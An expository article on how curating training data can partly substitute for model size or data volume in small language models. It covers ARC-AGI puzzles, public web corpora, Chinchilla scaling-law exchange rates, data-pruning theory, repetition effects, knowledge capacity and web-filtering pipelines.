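# Training-data curation as a substitute for scale in small models

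## Small models, few-shot tasks and public datasets

Training-data curation is the deliberate choice of what a machine-learning model learns from. It includes selecting existing text, rewriting it, generating new examples, checking them and deciding on the mix. A developer who wants a better small language model could instead make the model larger or train it on more public data, but both take a lot of computing, and some tasks have very little public data. How far curation can substitute for model size or data volume depends on the task and on what counts as a substitute.

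### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Training repeatedly adjusts all of them so that the network's output moves closer to the examples. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size because it determines how much memory the model needs and roughly how much arithmetic each word of output requires. There is no agreed cut-off for "small", but a range of about 7 million to 4 billion parameters includes both puzzle solvers trained from scratch and language models that run on a phone. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion.

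A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, typically a word or a piece of one. Given some text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to make these predictions on a large body of general text, usually in one or a few passes, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training on narrower material, such as solved mathematics problems, to make the model better at a particular kind of task.

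Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, estimate the number of operations needed to train a model as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28.8 billion tokens therefore needs about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, which they put at 240 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics chip. This amount of data follows a common rule of thumb of about twenty tokens per parameter, which earlier work had found close to the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

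### Few examples, or few tokens

Sample efficiency is how much a model learns per training example or token. People measure it by counting the examples or tokens a model needs to reach a given score. But they use the term, and its synonym "data efficiency", for counts of two different things.

Some researchers measure data efficiency by counting labelled examples of the target task. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) defines a task as data-efficient if a model needs few such examples to master it. On many of the tasks it studied, performance had levelled off by 5,000 examples. A few-shot task is the extreme case, in which the model has to work out the rule from a handful of solved examples, called demonstrations. GPT-3 read its demonstrations as part of the input text, with no change to its parameters. Other systems train briefly on the demonstrations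 before they answer, a technique known as test-time training.

Other work counts every token the model has trained on. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) rates a training recipe by how much data the standard recipe would need to match it. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest in pretraining on limited data, caps the corpus at 100 million words, or 10 million in its stricter track. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) notes that even BERT, a small model by today's standards, trained on over 3 billion words, far more than a person takes in over a lifetime.

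A model can learn a new task from few examples and still depend on a large amount of related training data. For example, a network trained on several million generated grid puzzles might solve an unfamiliar puzzle from three demonstrations, but it has also learned from millions of similar ones. François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that unlimited training data lets experimenters "buy" skill and so hides how well a system generalises. Curating training data is one way to do this. The resulting skill can still be useful, but a high few-shot score doesn't show how much of it came from earlier training on similar tasks.

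### How an ARC puzzle works

Chollet's paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI. Each task has its own hidden rule, and solving it requires no language and no knowledge of the world beyond basics such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC is a good test of curation because each task deliberately includes only a few demonstrations, and web text has little obvious bearing on the answer.

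ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, includes a puzzle with two-by-two grids in its *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*. The numbers stand for colours, and 0 is the background. In the first demonstration, a 1 in the top-left corner becomes four 1s. In the second, a 4 in the bottom-left corner becomes four 4s. In the third, a 6 in the same corner becomes four 6s. The test input has an 8 in the bottom-right corner.

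The answer is four 8s, because the rule is to fill the grid with whichever colour is not background. No demonstration contains an 8 or a mark in the bottom-right corner, so a solver that had only memorised the pairs would have nothing to copy. The demonstrations don't fully determine the answer, though. All three fit equally well with the rule that a mark in the left column fills the grid and a mark in the right column does nothing. People don't consider that rule, because they already have a sense of which rules are natural. A model gets that sense mostly from its training data.

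The real tasks described in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) are harder. They use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours and typically include two to five demonstrations. In one example, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole that matches its shape.

ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)* describes strict scoring rules. The solver chooses the height and width of the output grid and fills in every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. It gets two attempts at each test input, so it can submit answers based on two different rules. A task counts as solved only if the solver gets every test input right. The pass@2 score is the share of tasks solved under these rules.

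### Public, semi-private and private tasks

There are two versions of the benchmark in this format. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019 and ARC-AGI-2 from 2025.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 tasks | ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 1,000 | Everyone; for training |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Everyone; for testing only |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize, plus outside companies whose models it tests |
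| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | A few trusted parties; for final contest scores |

Testing a commercial model requires sending it the questions, so ARC Prize uses a semi-private set for these tests. The companies agree to retain no data, but ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak over time. Contest entries run without internet access, which keeps the private set much safer, though each score still reveals a little about the tasks. Chollet and his co-authors estimate that contestants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2024.

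That was one reason for a second version, ARC-AGI-2. Another was that 49% of those private tasks had been solved by at least one entry in the 2020 contest, mostly through brute-force search over possible programs. For the new version, Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 people, kept only evaluation tasks that at least two people had solved, and matched the evaluation sets so that human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them.

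Researchers usually report a small model's score on the public evaluation set, which affects how the score should be read. On ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks are easier than the hidden ones. ARC Prize considers a gap between public and semi-private scores normal if it is at most 10 points on ARC-AGI-1 or 3 points on ARC-AGI-2. The contestant ironbar found in *Data Understanding* that the 1,000 training tasks of ARC-AGI-2 include almost all the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. A model trained on the whole set has therefore probably seen most of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks and their answers. This is contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in the training data, and it can be unintentional.

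*PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated by reasoning models, so it is no longer much of a test for the largest models. It is still an open question how much of that performance a model hundreds or thousands of times smaller can reach, and with what data.

### What a small team can download

Most public pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of website snapshots running since 2007. The raw text is full of navigation menus, spam and gibberish, so researchers publish cleaned versions. Three of these are common baselines.

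Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face built FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus, because the makers of leading open models had stopped publishing their pretraining data. They then kept only the pages that a classifier rated as educational, which left the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They designed the classifier's ratings to favor grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that highly technical pages would not dominate.

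DCLM came out of a research competition that Li and colleagues set up to compare training sets, which is hard to do when the models also differ in design and computing budget. They released a pool of 240 trillion tokens, fixed the model and training recipe at each of several sizes, and let participants vary only the data. "The DCLM dataset" usually refers to their own best selection from the pool, which contains 3.8 trillion tokens.

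NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC is meant to provide more distinct text than DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) note in *Nemotron-CC* that the strict filters behind those two datasets remove around 90% of the text, and that near-duplicates make up some 80% of what remains. They estimate that DCLM has about 1 trillion distinct tokens and FineWeb-Edu about 0.2 trillion, which is little for a company planning a 15-trillion-token training run. Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion distinct tokens of real text and another 1.9 trillion that a language model wrote by rephrasing web pages.

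Small teams seldom run short of general web text. At twenty tokens per parameter, a 1.4-billion-parameter model needs 28 billion tokens, and even the distinct part of FineWeb-Edu is seven times that. Developers do often train small models far beyond this ratio; *IMU-1* (2026) lists 600 billion training tokens for SmolLM-360M, which has 360 million parameters. Small teams instead lack particular kinds of text, above all text in which someone reasons step by step. *It's All Training* (2026), which presents a fully synthetic corpus (one written by models rather than collected from people), identifies the lack of explicit reasoning as a central weakness of web-derived data.

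These corpora are also already heavily curated, and nearly a third of Nemotron-CC is synthetic. When a paper reports that its curated data beats "public data", it matters a good deal which public data was the baseline, because raw crawl is much easier to beat than FineWeb-Edu.

Wikipedia is the usual choice for clean, factual text written to inform readers. It is small. *It's All Training* used a version with roughly 9 billion tokens of English. In the same work, an automatic document rater scored Wikipedia level with the synthetic corpus on safety but lower on reasoning. The people who ran the comparison had also built the synthetic corpus, but the lower reasoning score is hardly surprising, since an encyclopedia reports conclusions rather than the reasoning behind them.

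Mathematics has two standard datasets, both with worked solutions. GSM8K has 7,500 training and 1,000 test problems at school level. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, paid people to write them to test multi-step reasoning at a level that would be hard but not hopeless for the models of the time. MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, has 7,500 training and 5,000 test problems from American high-school competitions. Both sets are tiny next to a web corpus, and their solutions present only the finished reasoning. In one MATH problem, the task is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose. The solution splits the count into two cases and adds them, with no false starts or checking, though a model learning to solve problems might benefit from seeing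 both.

The ARC training tasks are the scarcest material. ARC Prize published them to demonstrate the format and introduce solvers to the basic concepts. In *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) count only around 1,000 puzzle pairs in the original dataset and judge that too few to train a model with even a few million parameters. The tasks also consist only of grids, with no statement of the rule behind each one.

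(Papers on web corpora often report scores on "ARC" as well. They mean the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions with no connection to the grid puzzles.)

### Two claims in one slogan

"Data substitutes for scale" can mean that better data lets a model reach the same score with fewer parameters, or that it lets a model of the same size reach that score after fewer tokens. Under the estimate that training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, halving either one halves the training compute, but only a smaller model also takes less compute each time it runs. The two claims need separate evidence, because a 600-million-parameter model might learn all it can from a tenth of the usual text and still score well below a model six times its size.

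Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2021 that pretraining on generated exercises brought a model of 0.1 billion parameters level with one 130 times larger, but matching the larger model meant little because both solved fewer than 6% of the MATH problems. *TinyGSM* (2023) made a more serious attempt to replace scale with data, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on school problems written by GPT-3.5. Zhao and colleagues showed that advertised parameter counts can be incomplete, since ARC solvers advertised at 7 to 27 million parameters also have a lookup table of about 448 million parameters that those figures exclude.

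*IMU-1* illustrates the claim about tokens, with an average score close to that of a similar-sized model trained on 56 times as many tokens. But its training also used a newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, so the result cannot be attributed to the data alone. When a small model is trained on synthetic data, its token count also leaves out the tokens used to train the model that generated that data. The cleanest evidence for either claim comes from comparisons like those in DCLM, where the models differ only in their data.

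Curation takes five main forms. Selecting means keeping only part of a public corpus, usually based on a classifier's score. Rephrasing means using a generator model, a language model that writes training data for another, to rewrite an existing document in a new form while keeping its content. Writing from seeds means using a generator model to build a whole training corpus around a small set of source texts, such as encyclopedia articles. Puzzle generation uses a program, the task generator, to produce new examples of a known rule, or new rules, with correct answers attached. Choosing reasoning traces means deciding which written step-by-step solutions, often from a stronger model, are worth learning from, then fine-tuning on those.

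## How the choice of examples changes what a model learns

Whether better data can stand in for a larger model depends on how much of the model's error comes from its data and how much from its size. A formula from DeepMind separates the two. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a single equation to the results:

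L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built to test it. N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 13 would have a loss of 2.58.

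E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure what follows "My sister lives in", for example. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's size, since a network with N parameters can only approximate the perfect predictor, however long it trains. B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training, since the model sees only a sample of text and adjusts its parameters a limited number of times.

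The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The last two terms are power laws, so each shrinks by a fixed proportion every time its input doubles. Doubling the tokens cuts the data term by about 18%, and halving that term requires about twelve times as many tokens.

Better data mainly affects the data term. If a model learns as much from each curated token as from two ordinary ones, the effect is the same as doubling D. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) adds a quality score to the data term and leaves the other two terms unchanged. It draws on older results about noisy data. In simple yes-or-no classification, for example, randomly flipping 10% of the labels does as much harm as losing 36% of the examples. The paper's own experiments added noise to the training text, a much cruder difference than that between a dull web page and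 a good textbook.

Under the formula, neither more data nor better data changes the size term. E, the loss floor, depends on the text. Simple, regular sentences are easier to predict, so they give a lower loss. But a model that predicts easy text well may still be poor at everything else. In *It's All Training*, preliminary fits suggested a lower loss floor for a synthetic corpus than for Wikipedia or educational PDFs. These losses are not directly comparable, because each model was predicting a different kind of text.

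### An exchange rate between data and parameters

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the original coefficients give a size term of 0.354 and a data term of 0.536, for a total loss of 2.58. Data worth twice as much per token would reduce the data term to 0.442, lowering the loss by 0.095. Achieving the same reduction by enlarging the model would take about 2.5 billion parameters.

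With 2 trillion tokens, the data term is already down to 0.148. Doubling the value of each token lowers it by only 0.026, a reduction that a developer could match with 1.25 billion parameters.

| 1-billion-parameter model | 20 billion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss due to model size | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.536 | 0.148 |
| Saving if each token is worth double | 0.095 | 0.026 |
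| Increase in parameters for the same saving | 2.5× | 1.25× |
| The same increase with refitted coefficients | 2.1× | 1.13× |

Developers accept such long training runs because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the resulting small model is cheap to run. According to the formula, better data helps these heavily trained models least.

The refitted coefficients come from *Chinchilla Scaling*, by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI. They recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. The original equation fitted these points poorly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original team's lead authors confirmed, and the original paper had rounded the exponents too much. The refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. It implies a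 best ratio of about twenty tokens per parameter, matching the rule of thumb, whereas the original equation implied about seventy. The exchange rate is somewhat worse for data under the refit, but the pattern is the same.

Better data also changes the best model size for a given amount of training compute. If each token is worth twice as much, the best model under both sets of coefficients is about 1.4 times as large and is trained on roughly 30% fewer tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an experimental study by Bi and colleagues that found the same tendency. Good data therefore replaces tokens more readily than parameters. A developer who needs a small model, say to run on a phone, can still improve it with better data, but one who is free to choose the size would train a larger model.

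These exchange rates are rough. DeepMind's training text was 45% general web pages and 30% books, with the rest from a second web corpus, news, code and Wikipedia. Its longest runs used about 500 billion tokens, so the 2-trillion-token column is an extrapolation. The formula also predicts only loss, so it can't be used to calculate a score on a reasoning test such as ARC. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that loss can be an imperfect guide to performance on language tasks. A 0.095 reduction in loss might come from slightly better guesses at common words, which would have no effect on grid puzzles, or from a new ability to do arithmetic.

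### Easy examples and hard examples

In the exchange rate, better data acts as a multiplier on D, which leaves the slow power law in place. Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that future methods aim to raise the exponents themselves, so that loss falls faster with each doubling. One theory describes how choosing examples could do this.

Suppose a model has to learn a cut-off between 0 and 1, where numbers above it are labelled "yes" and numbers below it "no". From a thousand random labelled numbers, the model can locate the cut-off to within about a thousandth. It would do equally well with only the two numbers nearest the cut-off, one on each side. If those two were selected from a pool of a million random numbers instead, the model could locate the cut-off to within about a millionth. A tiny training set can therefore keep improving if it is selected from larger and larger pools.

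Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, worked out a similar effect for the perceptron, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and answers yes or no according to the sign. A "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels random inputs, and a "student" tries to recover those weights. The researchers briefly train a trial student and measure how far each example lies from its dividing line, calling distant examples easy and close ones hard. They then discard some examples and train a new student on the rest.

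With randomly chosen examples, the student model's error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, because each new one is more likely to repeat information from earlier ones. With hard examples, the error can fall exponentially or faster, but only if the share of the pool that is kept shrinks as the pool grows. If the share is fixed, the error eventually goes back to falling as a power law.

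When data is scarce, easy examples are a better choice than hard ones because they best show roughly where the dividing line between classes runs. Hard examples only help to place the line more precisely, so a model trained on a few of them alone overfits to details. With plenty of data, the easy examples become redundant and hard ones are the better choice. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch from easy to hard when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

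The gains on real images were smaller than one might expect from the theory. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the best ranking methods made it possible to discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Fine-tuning required a smaller share of the data. A model pretrained on a large image collection did as well when fine-tuned on only 10% of CIFAR-10 as on all of it, presumably because pretraining had taught it most of what the easy examples contain.

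The method also needs an accurate ranking. If the trial student's dividing line is 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24% of a large pool gives no further benefit. At 20 degrees off, that limit rises to 46%. Most of the ranking methods the team tested worked poorly on ImageNet, including some that had done well on smaller datasets.

### When a small set beats the full one

Sorscher and colleagues' theory assumes that every label is correct, which is seldom true of answers written by a language model. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) allows for wrong labels. It assumes two classes, inputs drawn from a high-dimensional normal distribution, and a learner that fits a linear rule by least squares. The labels come from a generator whose dividing line may be tilted from the true one. A tilt of 18 degrees makes 10% of the labels wrong. A separate pruner,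 which may also be inaccurate, selects which examples to keep.

With abundant data and an accurate pruner, the learner does best with hard examples if the generator's labels are accurate, and with easy ones if they are poor. A generator with a tilted dividing line mostly mislabels examples close to the true line, so the hard examples are the most likely to have wrong labels.

They also compared hard subsets of various sizes with the full dataset in four simulated settings:

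| | Accurate generator | Inaccurate generator |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| Abundant data | Keep a small, hard subset | Keep everything |

In the theory, removing correct examples can help only because the learner gives every retained example equal weight. An ideal learner would never do better without the uninformative examples, because it could give them less weight. Neural networks have limits too, but their thresholds may not be the same.

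Dohmatob and colleagues tested the prediction on ImageNet, using one model to both label and select images. Easy examples worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, and hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. They also used the theory to explain why studies of mathematical reasoning disagree about small training sets. In their account, the base language model is a strong generator for most contest problems and a weak one for the hardest. This explanation is weaker evidence than the ImageNet test because they were interpreting results other teams had already published.

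If the theory applies to grid puzzles, the original ARC tasks are too few to prune. But a task generator can produce almost any number of correct examples, so choosing the hard ones might help.

### When good data runs out

Selection reduces the supply of data. If a developer keeps the best tenth of a corpus but doesn't shorten the training run, the model trains on that tenth ten times as often. Goyal, Maini and colleagues studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), using CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and applied a popular filter that kept about 10%.

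When the models had seen 128 million samples, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy over 18 tasks by 7.5%. The advantage shrank with further training. Past about 450 million samples, when the models trained on filtered data had seen each pair more than thirty times, the unfiltered data gave better results.

To find out why, the team ranked the pairs by quality and trained a separate model on each of the top four tenths. The better groups had steeper learning curves. The exponent was −0.18 for the best group and −0.10 for the worst of the four, so ten times as many fresh samples would remove about 34% of the avoidable error for the best group and 21% for the worst. Unlike the multiplier in the exchange rate, a better exponent becomes more valuable as fresh data accumulates.

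Repeating the best data reduces the benefit of selecting it. Goyal and colleagues model this decline with a half-life, the number of passes after which a dataset's exponent has halved. After about four passes, another pass through the best tenth was worth less than a first pass through the worst of the four groups. The best filter therefore depended on the length of training. According to their fitted curves, ImageNet accuracy was highest with the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs.

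These thresholds apply to image-caption models, which commonly train for 30 or 40 passes, while language models rarely go beyond three or four. For language models, Goyal and colleagues cite Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that repeating text beyond four passes adds almost nothing compared with fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text also uses half-lives. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the formula wrongly assumes extra passes never make a model worse on new text.

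English Wikipedia has roughly 9 billion tokens. A 1-billion-parameter model trained only on it would make just over two passes to reach 20 billion tokens, but more than 220 to reach 2 trillion. A web filter that is ideal for the short run could therefore leave far too little text for the long one. Anyone comparing two filters should test them at the training length they intend to use.

### How many facts fit in a small model

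A fact may need to appear many times in the training data before a model can recall it, though not necessarily in the same words. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They drew these details at random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. For instance, a birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities contains about 16 bits.

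After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and shapes. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit. Since 20 million of the training biographies contain about 1 billion bits, a model with 1 billion parameters has room for around 40 million people at the 2-bit rate. When every exposure to a fact used the same sentences, the models could store the facts but could hardly ever use them to answer questions.

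Other measurements of model capacity give different constants. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels. In each case, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model half the size can store about half as much.

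This is harder to apply to real knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much higher estimate by Lu and colleagues, that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. The estimates cover different collections of facts, but the gap is still a reason to treat both with caution. A model with a few hundred million parameters is far too small by either estimate.

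Limited capacity may help a model learn to solve puzzles. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise their training data until they reach capacity, and only then begin to learn general patterns instead. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 7-million-parameter model can hold about 25 million bits, or roughly 8,000 full-size ARC grids with random colours. Real grids are smaller and more regular, so the model could probably memorise the thousand public training tasks. Several million generated puzzles would probably exceed its capacity, which would push it towards learning rules that many puzzles share.

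### What junk text does

Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with junk, which they simulated with biographies of 100 million other people, too many for the models to see any one of them often. The junk made up seven-eighths of the tokens. The models still saw each useful fact 100 times, so training was eight times as long, but they stored only about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without junk.

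Junk seems mainly to slow down the learning of useful facts rather than fill up the available space. The models had learned almost nothing from the junk, and more exposure to the useful facts recovered most of the loss. Compared with training on 100 exposures and no junk, the shortfall dropped from 20-fold to 3-fold at 300 exposures, 1.5-fold at 600 and 1.3-fold at 1,000. However, 1,000 exposures with junk take 80 times as much training as 100 without it.

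The damage came from a constant supply of new, arbitrary details, such as the serial numbers on product pages. Junk text that described the same 1,000 people over and over did no measurable harm. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful passage reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold, and eliminated it at 300 exposures. Web addresses might work as markers in practice, since a model could learn that pages from Wikipedia tend to be informative.

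This is a good argument for filtering, although the experiment was an extreme case. Real web pages contain grammar, common facts and other things worth learning, so discarding them removes useful training data, unlike discarding random biographies. Synthetic text can also contain junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model write the biographies, it added irrelevant details that used up some of the capacity of the models trained on them.

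### What better data cannot repair

With unlimited data of perfect quality, the data term in the Chinchilla equation disappears but the size term remains, so a model with 1 billion parameters would never get below a loss of about 2.04 on DeepMind's mix of text. With the same coefficients, a model with 10 billion parameters reaches that loss after about 800 billion ordinary tokens. The exact figures depend on the fit.

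If a task requires more independent facts than a model can store, better data can determine which facts it learns but can't enable it to store them all. Letting the model look up facts in an outside source would help, though that changes the system and not just its training data.

A developer can avoid part of this limit by training the model for a narrower task. The floor of 2.04 applies to predicting a broad mixture of web pages, books, news and code, and a puzzle solver needs almost none of that. The small models in *It's All Training* show the drawback of a narrower corpus. They do well for their size on several benchmarks but fall well behind on those that test broad web knowledge, because their training data came from a limited set of articles. The loss equation and the measurements of stored facts don't give the size of the smallest network that can infer an unfamiliar grid rule from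 three demonstrations.

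## Selecting text from public web data

Developers who select text choose which documents a model sees, and how often, without changing the documents. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes one source of such documents, a two-week crawl of 2.2 billion pages. Only about a third of those pages had addresses new to the archive, so much of the rest probably repeats earlier crawls.

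### From web page to clean text

A web page arrives as HTML, the code that tells a browser how to lay it out, with the main text among menus, adverts and cookie notices. An extraction program tries to separate the main text from the rest. Later filters can't restore anything it wrongly drops, such as the formulas on a mathematics page. *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus made from Common Crawl snapshots of 2013 to 2024, used the open-source extractor Resiliparse, then kept only the pages that a language classifier rated as more likely than not to be English.

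The next step is to apply hand-written rules. One common rule discards a page unless most of its words contain a letter, and others check for repeated lines or too many digits. These rules take little compute but are imprecise. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of text planted online to spoil training data, tested two complete cleaning pipelines on ordinary web pages. FineWeb's pipeline kept 33% of the pages, and the pipeline for C4, an older web corpus, kept 47%. On real technical documentation, C4's pipeline kept about half and FineWeb's kept only 0.3%. That would be a heavy loss for anyone training a small model to write code, and FineWeb-Edu has the same gap because its builders started from FineWeb.

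Deduplication removes repeated text, which would otherwise take up training steps without teaching the model much. Exact copies are easy to find, since identical documents have identical hashes (short fingerprints computed from the text). Removing them cut CuraWeb from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blacklist of spam and adult sites removed another 5%.

Near-duplicates, such as one press release on fifty news sites, need a looser test. The usual method, MinHash, gives each document a set of fingerprints. The fraction of fingerprints that match between two documents estimates the fraction of word sequences they have in common. Comparing every pair would take too long, so the program puts the fingerprints into groups and compares only documents that match on a whole group. With 16 groups of four fingerprints, the probability of comparing two documents that have a fraction s of their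 word sequences in common is 1 − (1 − s⁴)¹⁶. This is over 99.9% when s is 80% and 12% when s is 30%.

### Training a quality classifier

The remaining text is readable, but most of it is still poor training data for a small model. Judging billions of pages carefully would be too expensive, so developers collect judgements on a small sample and train an inexpensive classifier to imitate them.

According to the textbook chapter *Pretraining data curation*, FineWeb-Edu began with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rating 500,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller classifier learned to predict those ratings and then scored all of FineWeb, which Penedo and colleagues had gathered from 96 crawls. The DCLM team trained a classifier without ratings, teaching it to distinguish examples of good text, including popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, from random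 web pages. The classifier, fastText, is a very fast program that averages learned values for the words in a document. It can pick up on vocabulary and phrasing but cannot check whether an explanation is right.

"Quality" therefore means resemblance to the examples labelled good. If those examples look like exam questions, the classifier will give similar pages high scores, and some of those pages may be copies of test items. *Gaperon*, by Godey and colleagues, found that neural quality filters amplify benchmark contamination.

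The classifier scores each page, and the developer picks the cut-off. A higher cut-off keeps fewer pages, but each is more likely to be good. The best cut-off depends on how long the model will train, as the experiments on repeated data showed.

Su and colleagues at NVIDIA built Nemotron-CC to get more text at the same quality. They report that combining several classifiers selected a larger and more varied set of good pages, presumably because a page that one classifier underrates may score well on another. Exempting high-scoring pages from the hand-written rules increased the yield again without hurting accuracy. They found that a model trained on the full dataset, which is much larger than DCLM, matched one trained on DCLM on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects.

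The choice among these corpora has a large effect on test scores. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) cites NVIDIA's own comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. The average score over ten tests was 60.1 for the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, 57.0 for DCLM and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu. This seven-point spread was larger than the gain from the change in network design that Allen-Zhu was studying.

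Selection can't explain the whole advantage, since the winning corpus also contains rephrased pages. The length of the run may also have hurt FineWeb-Edu's results. Su and colleagues estimate that it has only 0.2 trillion distinct tokens, so a model would have trained on each distinct passage about five times.

### Mixing the sources

A mixture lets the developer show a model good text often and mediocre text occasionally, instead of keeping or discarding each page based on a cut-off. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open model-building project, sets the proportions of its mixture. The team combined 152 open datasets, removed 2.1 trillion tokens of duplicates, and sorted the remaining documents into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands. It then trained more than a thousand small models, each on a different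 mixture, and used the results to fit a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the share of each bucket. The team kept low-quality text in the pool, arguing that a model will encounter messy text in use.

On a much smaller budget, Yin Li (2026), in *L20-Edu-135M*, ran the full training pipeline for a 135-million-parameter model on one GPU. The model trained first on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, then on 3 billion tokens from a mixture of more FineWeb-Edu (40%), educational pages from DCLM (30%) and smaller amounts of academic papers, Wikipedia, mathematics and other text. The filters for the second stage rejected about 70% of the candidate documents.

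The model averaged 41.5% on six standard tests, against 47.7% for SmolLM-135M, which is the same size and was trained on 600 billion tokens. That is 87% of SmolLM's score with 2% of the tokens, but this comparison overstates the model's performance because guessing alone would score around 29%. The model's improvement over guessing was about two-thirds of SmolLM's. Li also notes that the result can't be attributed to any of the filters, since there was no matching run without them.

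### Choosing between datasets with small trial runs

The only sure way to compare two datasets is to train the intended model on both. This is too expensive for large models, so teams train smaller ones on each dataset and assume that the ranking will be the same for the large model.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that the ranking of two datasets can change with the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each training step, even when the model stays the same. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on DCLM and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it, using two learning rates that a practitioner might reasonably pick. DCLM gave better loss and benchmark results at the lower rate, but the stricter version was better on both at the slightly higher rate.

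Their explanation starts from a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on held-out text by approximately

−ηa + ½η²c

Here, a measures how closely the direction in which the dataset moves the parameters matches the direction that would improve results on the held-out text. The second term accounts for curvature. The slope changes as the parameters move, so a long step can overshoot, and c measures how badly.

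In an invented example, dataset A has a = 1 and c = 10, while dataset B has a = 0.9 and c = 4. At η = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0095 with A and 0.0088 with B, so A looks better. At η = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.05 with A and 0.07 with B, so B looks better even though only η has changed.

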